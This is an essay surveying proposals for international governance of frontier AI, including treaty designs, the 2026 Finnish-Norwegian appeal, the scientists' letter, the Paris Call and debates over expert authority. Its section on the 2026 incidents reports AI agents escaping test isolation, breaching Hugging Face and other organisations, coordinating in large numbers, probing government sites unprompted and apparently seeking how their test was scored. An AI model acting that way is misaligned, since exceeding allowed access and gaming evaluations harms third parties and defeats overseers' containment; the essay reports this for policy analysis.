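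The treaty's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions are weaker. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the member states must ensure that development stops, and they bear the final responsibility for enforcement. Suppose an institute runs the biological-weapon test halfway through a model's training and finds too much uplift. It can declare the risk unacceptable, but its government has to stop the company. No common political body exists to overrule the institute, so a government that disagreed could fail to act.

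Institutes may also disagree. Foreign institutes may lack the security clearance to test a model thoroughly, so they would often have to accept the home institute's result. The treaty has no procedure for when the British institute thinks an American model is dangerous and the American institute does not.

Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military models as well, and they think it needs both the United States and China. Several other proposals would let one international laboratory train models nobody else may train, but they reject this exemption. Leaving it out avoids having a body that enforces limits on others while building more powerful AI itself.

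### A council led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, want to stop most frontier AI development (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that finding out could take decades.

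An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit other states with significant power over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Under the Council, a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the lower limit in under three hours and the upper one in about twelve days. The ban would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

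The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Members would track chips, limit chip exports, and pressure other countries with sanctions. They would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

Technical staff would need far more discretion over research than over computing. They can check a training run against a computing limit, but to restrict a line of research they must predict what it will lead to. This is especially difficult for safety research, which would have to continue because the agreement is meant to last until researchers solve the safety problem, and they could study existing models in the meantime. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, as training on human ratings did. Allowing too many such methods would defeat the agreement,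 while allowing too few would delay the work that could end it.

Scher and colleagues don't expect the two powers to accept the technical body's findings on trust, so the agreement also supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, exposing some secrets, ending the American lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Other countries would have to follow limits set by the two rival powers, and many would probably resent this even if they feared superintelligence.

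| Design | Political control | Technical arm | What the technical arm could decide | How governments could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society | Standards staff, possibly with monitors | Left open | Left open |
| Trager and colleagues | The states that establish it | Certifiers | Whether a country's oversight meets the standards | Trade with uncertified countries anyway |
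| Scholefield and colleagues | Each member state within its own borders | National AI institutes | The computing threshold, and whether a model's risk is acceptable | Fail to enforce a pause |
| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | A technical body | How to coordinate the restrictions and checks | Change the rules through the Council |

### The incidents of 2026

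Scholefield and colleagues warned in 2025 that the public and politicians might support a treaty only after AI had done visible harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents it believed were isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

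At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets, and the people running the tests had thought the barriers were good enough.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

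The leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. They ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

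By that day, twenty-two leaders had signed, from the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea had not signed, though the list remained open. Only five of the ten members of the network of AI institutes had signed.

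The appeal doesn't specify who would run the institution or whether it could make binding decisions. Its most original element is the power to convene states. If experts decided that a model had crossed a threshold, governments would have to meet. For instance, if a model passed an agreed mark on the biological-weapon test, ministers would have to discuss it within a set time, though they could still decide to do nothing.

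### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, scientists from 34 countries called for a body with a narrower job. It would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks and under independent oversight until better barriers exist.

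The letter's published list had 406 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Developers would have to report containment failures to the new body, though the letter gives no one any legal power. The scientists want governments and experts in AI and computer security to help design the body, so its political organ and voting rules are still undecided.

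Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He argues that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and aren't evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. The signatories partly agree about the engineering, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). LeCun's point is a good reason not to treat the incidents as proof of an approaching catastrophe, but it hardly counts against containment standards, which exist to prevent engineering failures.

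Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compares the register to air accident investigations, from which the whole industry learns. Arab48 also reports his view that countries could share incident reports without adopting the same regulations. This makes the register one of the easier proposals to accept. Developers may still dislike it, because a detailed report could show competitors and attackers where their security is weak. Delaying publication would reduce this risk.

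Some officials doubt that they need a new body. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked with other G7 ministers in September about a different idea, a technology stability board that would assess models.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video. Their *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has more practical detail than the September appeal but doesn't propose an agency.

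Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, testing tools and results. The signatories expect the network of AI institutes to help make results comparable across countries.

Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. They will support independent testing only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets them keep their current access rules. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. National authorities keep control of safety standards, and the signatories commit only to exploring whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

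The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that all three took part in the meeting, but it also counts only six signatories. The Canadian list includes ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, which Bengio founded.

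The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The omission may only be an editing mistake, but verification is the part that would require someone to check whether the promises are kept.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Their criticism is fair, since the declaration has no timetable, no penalties and no shared limit on risk. It may still help with sharing safety techniques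 if the repository fills up with good protocols.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI high on the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to instead

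The US government has preferred promises from companies and direct talks with China. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and, according to CNA, has no formal means of enforcement. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

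| Text | Who signed | Who did not | Body proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan | An institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together |
| White House accord, September | President Trump and six American companies | Foreign governments took no part | None |
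| Scientists' letter, October | 406 people, including Hinton and Bengio | LeCun | A body for containment standards and an incident register |
| Paris Call, November | Six states (nine on the Dutch list), ten companies and four civil society groups | United States, China, Google, Meta | None |

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments that would run Scher and colleagues' Executive Council are now talking, but they have no shared technical staff to check what either side says about an incident.

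In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government wanted to base in Shanghai. China presented it largely as a way to spread AI's benefits to developing countries. It could become a channel for sharing safety techniques, but American companies would be unlikely to accept certificates from a body that China led. UN members could take up the Finnish-Norwegian idea at meetings set for December 2026 and May 2027, though the United States has rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

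### One central agency or several bodies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare a central organisation with a collection of separate ones.

A central agency would have more political weight than several separate bodies and could more easily keep its rules consistent. Developers and states could not choose the most lenient forum. Small countries could take part more easily, since they can send someone to one organisation's meetings but not to ten. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and argues for an agency with binding powers, on the grounds that no state can escape the changes AI will bring and that each country's AI policy affects others. This agency would make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. It would start as a forum for debate and take on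 more powers as support grew.

Supporters of separate bodies can reply that several forums sometimes coordinate without a central body, and that having a choice of forum is useful when the main one is deadlocked. After Fukushima, for example, the EU made some nuclear safety reviews compulsory, which the IAEA's members had refused to do. The plan to begin as a forum also depends on governments handing over powers later, which they may never do, especially where AI affects national security.

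The most obvious objection to a central agency is that it would be slow. The more members it has, the longer they take to agree, and strict rules may keep important states out. But members can settle the parts that take longest to negotiate once and leave the details to a quicker procedure, provided they are willing to be outvoted. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, can tighten an existing limit on ozone-depleting substances by majority vote.

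A central agency would also give companies and powerful states a single target to capture. Separate bodies are not necessarily safer, since the NSA got its weak random-number generator into both ISO's and NIST's standards. Several small bodies may each have too few experts to notice that someone is misleading them. Paying for independent technical staff would help more than creating more committees.

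Cihon, Maas and Kemp, whose main concern is design, conclude that a well-designed central body covering closely related issues could be valuable, but that locking in a badly designed one might be worse than having none. To reduce that risk, states could require a new agreement after a few years, as INTELSAT's founders did, but members who benefited from the first design would still try to keep it.

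These arguments matter more for some tasks than for others. The case for a single incident register is strong, because serious failures are rare and every developer can learn from each one. If the register worked badly, governments could replace it without much harm. A single agency that licensed every frontier model would do far more damage if its rules were wrong.

### Whether the experts should have the last word

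Governments that created an agency would still have to decide how much to leave to its experts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, think a computing threshold may need revision every couple of months. Another proposal would have member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold each year. If this came entirely from more efficient methods, a developer that needed 10²⁴ operations to train a dangerous model this year could train an equally dangerous one next year with about a third as many, and the new model would escape a limit that diplomats had not yet lowered.

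Governments could get this speed and keep the final decision by letting an expert revision take effect immediately but expire after ninety days unless a political council confirmed it. The EU's AI Act, an American executive order that President Trump later revoked and a vetoed Californian bill all provided for officials to revise their computing thresholds. But those officials answer to a government or legislature that can correct them, while an international body's staff would be further from any voter.

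Expert control is also attractive because ministers may be reluctant to stop a company that employs thousands of their voters, or one whose model the armed forces want. But governments can still influence experts through appointments, budgets and access. The White House used access when it asked companies to withhold models from the British institute, and so did not need to overrule the institute's findings. An agency that could order a pause would be equally helpless if it were denied access to the model.

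Accountability is a serious problem. A mistaken pause might cost a company billions of dollars and delay useful medical research, and the public could not vote out the experts who ordered it. Supporters can answer that judges and central bankers also make decisions with large consequences without standing for election. An agency could publish its reasons and let developers appeal. But judges can usually rely on more settled rules, and the British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

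The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, would develop tests strong enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts build a biological weapon. The experts could then order a pause only with strong evidence, which might come too late. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, so any serious doubt would lead to a pause. Few frontier models could be proven safe with today's tests, so the experts would in effect be deciding whether frontier development should continue at all. Elected governments have a much better claim to make that decision.

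One objection is that states won't join an agency whose experts can bind them. The usual reply is that states can consent in advance to a procedure, as they do when they ratify the ozone treaty. This reply is more convincing for states that need something from the other members than for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by putting those two countries in charge, which leaves other countries with much less say.

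States would give up less under the Finnish-Norwegian call. If the experts' only power were to make governments meet when a model crossed a threshold, a state could still reject their advice, but it could not easily claim that it was never warned. The experts would still need a right to test the models, because otherwise a developer could avoid the meeting by withholding its test results.
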